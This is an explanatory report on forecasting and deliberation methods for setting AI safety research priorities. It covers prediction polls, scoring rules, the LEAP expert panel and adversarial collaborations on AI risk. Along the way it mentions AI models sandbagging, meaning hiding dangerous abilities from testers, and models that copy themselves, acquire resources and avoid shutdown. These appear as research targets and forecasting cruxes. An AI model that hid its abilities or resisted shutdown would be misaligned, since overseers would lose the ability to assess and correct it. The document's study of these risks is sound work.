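The moderator can influence the ranking by reacting to ideas during the meeting. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, reported that very slight negativity during the meeting can significantly change the final vote. Private voting hides each panellist's choice from the others, but it doesn't prevent this influence, because panellists vote after hearing the moderator's reactions, such as a sigh at an idea.

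Finally, everyone sees who reads out which idea. In another of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, students worked alone on how to reduce the number of foreign workers, a controversial topic on campus. They averaged 33 ideas when nobody mentioned an evaluation, and 15 when they expected other students to watch a recording. A panellist who will read a list aloud in front of an employer or funder has a similar reason to leave ideas off it. The moderator can instead collect unsigned cards and read them out. In a small field, though, the others may still guess who wrote what, and the discussion that follows cannot be anonymous.

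## How do prediction polls turn research priorities into questions that can be scored?

In a prediction poll, the organiser checks forecasts against what happened, and forecasters gain or lose influence over later group forecasts according to their scores. Panellists in a Delphi study or a nominal group usually face no consequences for being wrong, because nobody checks their answers later. Prediction polls can address fewer research priorities than the other two methods, because someone must first turn part of a priority into a forecasting question.

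### From a question to a group forecast

Wording the question is often the hardest part, as the four panellists found when they disagreed about what counts as a "working" test for sandbagging. A scorable version of their question might be: "By 31 December 2028, will a government AI institute publish a blind trial on at least 40 models in which one method catches 90% of the sandbagging models and wrongly flags at most 5% of the others?" The organiser must also name a judge for doubtful cases.

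Even careful organisers can write ambiguous questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe dropping a question on the use of AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. A clear question can also miss the event people care about. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

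Forecasters then give probabilities, usually with reasons, and in most polls they can update these as they learn more. The organiser can calculate a Brier score for each day the question is open and average the results, which rewards being right early. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who said 40% for the first half of the period and 90% for the second scores (0.36 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.185, while someone who said 90% throughout scores 0.01.

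It takes many questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time. A person who always says 60% still scores better than a person who always says 70% whenever the event doesn't happen, which is three times in ten. It would take more than 300 questions about such events to clearly distinguish the better forecaster's lead from luck.

The Brier score gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe, but Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for the top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts. If only first place wins a prize, someone who believes an event is 80% likely may have a better chance of winning by forecasting 99%.

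Finally, the organiser combines the forecasts. Suppose forecasters A, B and C give 80%, 70% and 60%, while D gave 30% eight months ago and has not updated it since. The organiser can give less weight to old forecasts such as D's, give more weight to people with better records, and then *sharpen* the combined forecast by moving it further from 50%.

| Step | Group forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
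|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean of all four | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Drop D's old forecast | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Weight A, B and C by 3, 2 and 1 for past accuracy | 73% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Sharpen | 88% | 0.01 | 0.78 |

Each step here makes the group forecast bolder, so it also makes a mistake more expensive.

### Why an average is too timid

The usual sharpening formula turns a group probability *p* into

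> p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where *a* sets the strength. With *a* = 1 nothing changes. With *a* = 2, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, while 0.30 becomes about 0.16 and 0.50 stays where it is.

There is a good reason to make the group's forecast more confident than the average. If two forecasters start from an even chance and each finds a different piece of evidence that favours "yes" by 7 to 3, each says 70%, and the average is 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds, get 49 to 9, and say 84%, which is what the formula gives with *a* = 2. Each forecaster was right to hedge against what they didn't know, but the average is just as hedged even though the group knows more than either member.

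Random error also pulls the average forecast towards the middle. If the right answer is 97%, a careless forecaster can be far too low but at most three points too high. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), cited by Murphy and colleagues, showed that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one.

But if both forecasters had read the same paper, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and 70% would be right. Sharpening to 84% would then worsen the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23. The right value of *a* depends on how much the panellists' information overlaps, and organisers normally estimate it from resolved questions, which are scarce in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among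 the field's main weaknesses. A safety funder that uses a value of *a* estimated from geopolitical questions is assuming that AI specialists share no more of their information than amateur forecasters of elections and wars do.

### Polls against markets

The main alternative to a prediction poll is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens. If the contract trades at 70 cents, the market's forecast is about 70%. Anyone with better information can make money by trading, which should make the price more accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told the University of Pennsylvania's newsletter that, in theory, markets should "always win" (Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*).

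Tetlock and colleagues tested this in a forecasting tournament in which five university groups predicted the answers to about 500 questions, such as whether a leader would stay in power. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or polls and compared their forecasts of 261 events over two seasons. Traders competed on earnings, while poll participants competed on Brier scores and worked alone or in teams of up to 15.

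In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. When Atanasov and colleagues gave less weight to older forecasts, gave more weight to better forecasters, and recalibrated the result, the team polls beat the markets. An organiser who publishes only the simple mean of a poll therefore has no reason to expect this advantage.

The polls' lead was largest at the start of long-running questions. This may be the most useful part of the result for research funders, who have to decide years before anyone knows what the work produced. But questions about world leaders have a long history of similar cases, which a new field of AI safety lacks.

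The 2017 comparison left out *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, who in this tournament were the top 2% of thousands of participants (Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*). The same research group studied them in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, published in final form in 2024. Small elite crowds were more accurate than larger ordinary ones in both prediction markets and polls, and the two methods were statistically tied. A market with an automatic trader that always quotes a price was more accurate than one where people had to find someone to trade with, especially on questions with little trading.

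So a funder probably needn't spend long choosing between a market and a poll. A poll is easier to arrange for a long list of obscure research areas, most of which would attract few traders, and it can collect reasons as well as forecasts. Neither system has a uniformly good record. An analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms found that forecasts generally matched the rate at which events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026)).

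### What would the money change?

A funder can't decide whether to pay for a sandbagging test just from a forecast that it has a 30% chance of success. Sarma and colleagues make the same criticism of AI forecasts in general, and recommend conditional questions tied to the choices that decision-makers face. For a research area, the organiser of a poll could ask, "If this area gets $10 million by the end of 2027, will it reach this measurable result by the end of 2029?" Forecasters also answer a matching question for the case where the area gets nothing. Once the funder has decided, the organiser cancels the question whose condition didn't come true and later scores the other.

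The reasons funders choose an area also affect its chance of success, so subtracting one answer from the other does not isolate the effect of the grant.

In an invented example, a funder chooses among 100 research areas, half of them promising. A grant adds ten percentage points to the chance of success in any area. The funder is a decent judge and gives grants to 40 of the promising areas and 10 of the others.

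| | Successes with a grant | Successes without a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Promising areas | 24 of 40 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Other areas | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All areas | 26 of 50 (52%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

A forecaster who knows how the funder chooses, but can't tell which areas are promising, should answer 52% and 18%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and will earn good scores, but they differ by 34 points. A funder who treated that difference as the effect of its money would overestimate the effect by a factor of more than three.

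Better-informed forecasters reduce the error but don't remove it. As long as the funder may know something forecasters don't, such as an unpublished result or the quality of the applicants, a grant to an area is evidence about the area itself. The bias can also go the other way. If a funder prefers to support stalled fields, its grants would look useless or even harmful.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) points out that forecasters might correctly say the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election, simply because an already bad economy helps the opposition win. One remedy Alexander describes is to split the question by other variables, such as the state of the economy before the vote, and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, too many for human panellists, though an AI forecaster could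 work through them. The AI forecaster would still go wrong if the variables left out an important reason for the result.

A funder has a better option, because it controls the decision. It can draw a few areas at random and let a coin decide whether each gets a grant. The steps would be:

1. Publish the full list of candidate areas and the result that each would have to reach.
2. Ask forecasters for both probabilities for every area, on the condition that the coin decides.
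3. Draw a tenth of the areas at random and toss the coin for each.
4. Choose among the remaining areas in the usual way, with the forecasts as one input.
5. Score only the forecasts for the areas in the draw.

Because the coin toss doesn't depend on anything about the area, the gap between the two forecasts now estimates the effect of funding. If the coin decided for all 100 areas in the example, about 20 of the 50 with grants would succeed (40%) and 15 of the 50 without (30%), which gives the true effect of ten percentage points. Because any area might end up in the draw, forecasters have a reason to think carefully about all of them.

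The draw will send some money to areas the funder considers weak and leave some strong ones unfunded. A funder can limit the damage by listing only areas it would be willing to fund. It also has to stop other donors from funding areas that lose the draw, or at least record when they do. With five areas on each side of the draw, the results alone would provide very little evidence about the effect of funding, because chance variation would be much larger than a ten-point difference. The draw ensures that the forecasts are about that effect, but the funder still has to rely on the forecasters' skill in estimating it.

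A prediction poll doesn't make up for choosing the wrong result to forecast. If $10 million depends on one trial, a team will build something that passes that trial. Even if the method fails on models that sandbag without being prompted to, forecasters who predicted the pass will still score very well.

### When nothing resolves in time

Many of the judgements behind a research priority can't be checked against an outcome before the funder has to act, and some never can be. Organisers can still get disciplined answers in several ways, but none of these replaces comparing a forecast with what happened.

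A *conditional tree*, a technique from the Forecasting Research Institute, connects a distant question to nearer ones. The interviewer asks a specialist which events in the next few years would most change their estimate of, say, an AI disaster by 2100. One such event might be testers discovering by the end of 2028 that a released model had hidden a dangerous ability from them. Suppose the specialist gives this event a 20% chance and the disaster a 5% chance. If the event happens, their estimate of the disaster rises to 13%, and if not, it falls to 3%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal the original estimate, as it does here (0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%). The specialist can then add later events to each branch. If there are several candidate events, the organiser can favour the one with the highest value of information, meaning the one whose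 outcome is expected to change the estimate most.

By 2029 the organiser can score the 20%. The 13% and the 3% remain unscored, so a good forecast of the near-term event doesn't prove that the specialist understands how that event is connected to the disaster. The tree also doesn't identify causes. If hidden abilities are a symptom of careless development, a tool that exposes them could leave much of the danger in place.

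*Reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces the missing outcome with another group's judgement. For example, an organiser might ask what share of deaths from hidden abilities a working detection method would prevent. The organiser puts skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close they come to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and answer sensibly, their best strategy is to do the same. The method also suits questions about effects that nobody can observe directly. Karger and colleagues used it to estimate how many lives different Covid-19 policies would save.

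In tests on questions that later resolved, reciprocal scoring was about as accurate as scoring people against the outcome. This is encouraging, but forecasters have also had the most practice with such questions. Two groups that share a mistake will reward each other for it. The method also discourages forecasters from using private knowledge. A specialist whose unpublished experiment points to 10%, but who expects everyone else to say 40%, can expect a better score by saying 40%.

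The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, is meant for sincere answers to questions without any checkable answer. Each panellist answers the question and also predicts what share of the panel will choose each answer. The panellist's score has two parts. One rewards accurate predictions of those shares. The other rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the panel predicted:

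> score for an answer = log (actual share ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose 30% of the panel say that sandbagging detection should be among the first areas funded, when the average prediction (a geometric mean) was 15%. Everyone who said yes gets a score of log 2, or about 0.69. The average prediction for "no" was 85%, so the 70% who said no each get about −0.19.

This favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Supporters of an area tend to expect more support for it than opponents do. Each person should therefore expect the rest of the panel to underestimate how common that person's opinion is, so their real opinion has the best chance of being "surprisingly common". Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy when everyone else is honest, the panel is large, and all members start from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have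 since learned.

Few safety panels would meet those conditions. AI specialists start from very different assumptions, and a panel of eleven is small. Panellists could also collude by all giving one answer and predicting that everyone would, and the scores would not reveal it. The main weakness is that the mechanism rewards sincere answers, and a panel can sincerely believe something false. Sincerity may be all a funder can ask for in a value judgement, but it is much better to score answers to factual questions against outcomes.

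### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest ongoing attempt to apply these ideas to AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute began the surveys in June 2025 and published the first results that November, with answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answered the same questions.

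Each month the panellists get five or six questions, with background data and written rules for resolving them. For numerical questions, they usually estimate the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. The institute doesn't keep questions open for forecasters to update their answers, but it plans to repeat some questions each year.

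The institute resolves questions from outside data where possible. If no data exist, it plans to ask the panellists on the resolution date for their best estimate of the true value. Murphy and colleagues also name reciprocal scoring as a possible third method, though none of the first three surveys used it.

Letting the panel decide the answer can cause confusion. In the first survey, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert answered 23%, and Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a person who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the wording of the finding.

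The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth, ninth and tenth surveys in spring and summer 2026. The eighth repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The ninth survey covered major risks and the tenth covered benefits. In the tenth, the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

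Few of the panel's forecasts have reached their deadlines, but events have already caught up with some of them.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
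| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics? | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, in November 2026 |

The programming score is the weakest of these cases because it rests on 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). The mathematics forecast came from a survey of 277 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Under the Brier rule, a 20% forecast of something that happens scores 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

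All three forecasts were too slow or look likely to be. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they still gave only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. But the early results exaggerate the pattern, because a forecast for 2030 that is too slow can be proved wrong in 2026, while one that is too fast can't be proved wrong until 2030. The three cases are also closely related, so they are weaker evidence than three independent mistakes would be. A funder should still take them seriously, since a panel that expects dangerous abilities to arrive later than they do will also undervalue research that has to be ready early.

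### What could a safety funder learn from LEAP?

The ninth survey is the most relevant to funders. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. These forecasts are useful evidence about where harm may arise, but they don't show whether research on infrastructure would prevent more harm than research on military systems.

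The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2% by 2050 for a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median is 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. As with funding, the four-point difference may not be the amount by which slowing AI down would reduce the risk, because a world with rapid progress probably also differs in investment, regulation and international rivalry, any of which might affect the risk. The institute says only that the comparison partly identifies the risk that rapid progress adds.

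As questions resolve, the institute plans to identify the panelists whose short-run forecasts are most accurate and look at their long-run forecasts, though it is uncertain whether their accuracy will carry over. In the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on the first 38 questions to resolve, so the results offer little help in choosing between the two groups (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

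Funders most need to know how outcomes would change if a particular line of safety research got money, but none of the forecasts in these surveys is conditional on that. The panel could answer such questions if someone wrote them. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which helped pay for LEAP, could award a small part of its budget by random draw and ask the panel, before the draw, what each grant would achieve.

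## What does structured adversarial collaboration do when experts disagree?

In a structured adversarial collaboration, experts who disagree work together to find out where their views differ and what evidence would bring them closer. If one panellist puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 20% and another at 0.1%, averaging their answers in a prediction poll won't show why they differ. Scoring the forecasts won't help either, since the outcome may not be known for decades.

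The method's best-known champion was Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics. *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025) reports that Kahneman complained in 2003 that scientific disputes without structure or standards were needlessly hostile. Normally one scientist publishes a critique, the other publishes a reply, and each picks their own evidence. Kahneman wanted opponents to design the research together. He had already tried this with Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec in a 1998 paper on regret, subtitled "A debate and partial resolution".

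The sandbagging dispute between panellists K and A in the invented Delphi study can illustrate the steps of structured adversarial collaboration. K wanted detection methods funded first, but A objected that researchers can test them only on models they have trained to sandbag.

K and A each start by stating the other's position until the other accepts it as fair. K may discover that A is sure the methods work on trained models and doubts only that the result carries over to other models. They then agree on a test and write down their predictions. For example, they could take a method developed on models that one laboratory trained to sandbag and try it on models that another team trained in a very different way. K predicts that it will catch at least 80% of them, A predicts less than 50%, and they agree that anything in between favours neither. A moderator whom both trust settles arguments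 about the design, and someone with no stake in the result runs the test. K and A publish the result together, along with anything they still dispute.

### What happened when two theories of consciousness failed their tests

The Cogitate consortium used this method on a much larger scale to compare two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a network's power to influence itself as a whole, and arises mainly towards the back of the brain.

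*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan two years before the results were published. Its co-authors included leading theorists from both camps, with Stanislas Dehaene representing workspace theory and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch representing integrated information theory. The two camps agreed beforehand which results would count as a pass or a failure.

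Neutral teams then showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that each theory got some predictions right but failed on others. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture lasted, but they did not.

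Dehaene, Koch and Tononi signed the paper that reported these failures, but neither camp gave up its theory. Ferrante and colleagues had tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises, and noted that theorists could revise those claims and keep the mathematical core. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an article from October 2026, the consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. The article also argues that weak measurements can't explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the pictures appeared. Both camps are still testing the theories, and Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache co-wrote a plan for experiments on mice and non-human primates (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated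 information theories of consciousness*).

A and K could end up in the same position. If the method caught 90% of the second team's models, A could still say that those models had also been trained to sandbag. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial remedy from another consciousness project. Theorists state in advance how confident they are in each prediction, so a failed prediction counts for more if they were confident in it. The paper also warns that organisers who insist on tests where every theory makes a prediction may test side issues.

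### Do the participants change their minds?

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations. The 29 who replied had worked on 13 of those collaborations. When asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, 10 said yes (34%), 7 said no (24%), and 12 said it was complicated (41%).

No one said that the results fitted the opponent's theory better than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their view enough. This could be ordinary bias, or both sides may have been partly right. One moderator thought they were, after seeing results suggesting that both "were perhaps exaggerating beforehand". People who expect to lose may also refuse to take part.

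None of the respondents rated the joint project below their other work, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of them only in the right circumstances. But all 29 came from projects that had ended in publication or were close to it, so the survey missed anyone whose collaboration had collapsed. Tetlock and Clark also promote the method and have taken part in such projects themselves. The survey is therefore better evidence about how to run a collaboration than about how often one succeeds. For example, moderators described pausing heated meetings and negotiating with each side in separate email threads, and one analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

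### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Tetlock also helped run the most detailed attempt to use the method on AI risk, a Forecasting Research Institute project in April and May 2023. It followed the institute's larger 2022 tournament on existential risk, in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about AI and did not persuade each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report that appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

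The institute recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists familiar with the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. All 22 forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

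For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls every two weeks, most of which were moderated. On each call, the two people summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, mainly questions that would have an answer by 2030. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

| Median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
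|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than expected after the release of GPT-4 that March.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for why the disagreement persisted: the participants misunderstood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about more than AI.

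They found moderate evidence against the first explanation. In a final survey, participants named the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups wrote, for instance, that killing every human being would be hard. But the organisers skipped the method's strictest check, which is to ask participants whether the other side had understood them. A few participants volunteered that it had not.

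### Measuring what a crux is worth

To test the second explanation, the institute needed a way to compare cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four longer questions. For each crux, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their forecast of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the forecast for a "no", since the two forecasts, weighted by the probabilities of "yes" and "no", must average to the participant's current belief, as in a conditional tree.

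One sceptic applied this rule without being asked. They put the chance of changing their forecast within seven years at about 50%, and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. They realised this meant their current forecast was too low, and multiplied it by ten.

Rosenberg and colleagues define the *value of information* of a question as how much knowing the answer would change one person's belief, in expectation:

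> value of information = P(yes) × shift if yes + P(no) × shift if no

They measure the shift from an old belief *q* to a new belief *p* on a logarithmic scale (to base 10), because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%:

> shift = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the main example, a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and has found a crux question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower the person's forecast to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%.

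| Answer | Chance | New forecast | Shift | Chance × shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 6.2% | 0.0536 | 0.0107 |
| No | 80% | 29.7% | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| Value of information | | | | 0.0127 |

For comparison, knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to this person. The crux is worth about 5% of that, which was typical for a concerned participant's best crux. The typical figure for sceptics was nearly 10%, though they had far less uncertainty to resolve.

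The 5% figure depends on the logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the crux would move the forecast by 7.5 on average and the crystal ball would move it by 37.5, so the crux would be worth 20% of the maximum. A funder should look at the forecasts as well as the percentage.

Many questions had no value because the answer would not have changed the person's forecast. One example on the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* page, which holds the study's data, is Eve (an alias), a sceptic whose forecast was 3%. She saw a 15% chance of severe AI-assisted cyberattacks by 2030, but her forecast would have stayed at 3% whether or not they happened. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

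The *value of discrimination* applies the same idea to two people. It is the amount by which their disagreement should shrink, in expectation, once they know the answer:

> value of discrimination = gap now − [P(yes) × gap if yes + P(no) × gap if no]

Here P(yes) combines the two people's probabilities using the geometric mean of their odds, and a logarithmic formula again measures the gap. If the result is positive, the question is a *convergent crux*; if it is negative, the answer will probably increase their disagreement.

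### Why the best shared crux closed only 5% of the gap

The institute compared all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. For 49 of these pairs, the best convergent crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This question was asked in a short and a long version. The pair in the middle of the ranking was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

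| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" from METR | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability of a "yes" is 22%, so the expected gap is a little under 22 points, about one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. If METR finds these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They will probably converge, but only because "no" is the more likely answer and would slightly reassure Yael.

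Each person's forecasts must average to their current belief, so if two people give a crux the same chance of a "yes", their gap cannot shrink in expectation, whatever they think the answer would mean. The gap between Blake and Yael should shrink because Yael gives a "yes" a higher chance than the compromise figure does.

A strong convergent crux therefore needs two people who disagree about what will happen soon but agree on what each outcome would imply. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical pair who both put the probability of extinction at 90% if AI brings explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it doesn't. One gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Their extinction forecasts are therefore far apart now, but they would nearly agree once they knew whether the growth had happened.

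The participants often disagreed about what the evidence would mean. When the institute asked about a year of 15% growth in the world economy by 2070, ten people said it would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people could control powerful AI.

Low forecasts also limit how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 0.5% chance to seeing evidence that would raise it to 20%. The events of a few years may also be weak evidence about the rest of the century. But the 5% figure is for a single question. The institute never asked how people would react if several cruxes came out the same way, so the answers together might close more of the gap.

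The two groups also trusted different people. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the most valuable to the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) Most sceptics said this wouldn't change their forecasts at all. The most valuable question to the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk would rise to at least 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly took a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply deferring to their friends.

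### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation, different expectations for the long run, had more support. At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of at least half the world's population, and a fall in typical human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
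|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. These estimates are close partly because the question was broader, since the two groups remained far apart on extinction this century. Nobody can check forecasts for the year 3000, but the answers do show that many sceptics took the danger seriously and expected it later. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

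A funder's choice of grants this year depends heavily on when it expects the danger. A funder that expects it in 2045 has good reason to pay for urgent work that one expecting it in 2450 would leave to later generations.

The fourth explanation, a difference in worldview, is harder to test. Sceptics tended to say that a long chain of things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said that a long chain of things would have to go right for it to survive. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger, and the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues saw this pattern throughout the discussions but did not measure it, and a study of 22 people chosen for their disagreement can't show how common it is.

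### From cruxes to a research agenda

Robinson and colleagues write that the results of an adversarial collaboration can help researchers decide which theories to invest time and resources in. A funder could go further and pay for the work that would settle the cruxes, but only some cruxes depend on research.

| Crux, to be answered by 2030 | What a funder could do | Whose forecasts would move |
|---|---|---|
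| Does a group like METR find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | Pay for better tests | Both groups: the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% on a "yes", and the median concerned participant from 25% to 23% on a "no" |
| Do most people who have studied alignment carefully accept a theoretical solution? | Pay for theory, with long odds: both groups gave it a 5% chance | The concerned group, from 25% to 2% on a "yes"; the median sceptic would not move |
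| Do two major powers declare war on each other and stay at war for a year? | Wait | Mainly the concerned group, from 25% to 40% on a "yes" |

The first of these is the best candidate for a grant. Tests can produce an answer within a few years, and people in both groups said the answer would affect their views. Before awarding the grant, the funder should ask participants to write down how they would interpret each result. Some people in the concerned group said a "yes" would worry them because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought. Others said it would reassure them because it would mean testers could catch dangerous abilities in time.

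A crux can also change beliefs without changing any decision. The institute's measure covers only beliefs, so a funder needs a second calculation. In the earlier invented example, one panellist thought that $10 million for sandbagging research would prevent four expected deaths, and another thought it would prevent 0.8. The rival hospital project would prevent one expected death and $30 million of damage. A funder who considers a death as bad as $20 million of damage would treat the hospital project as equivalent to preventing 2.5 deaths. If the two panellists are equally likely to be right, the sandbagging project would prevent 2.4 expected deaths, so the funder should choose the hospital project.

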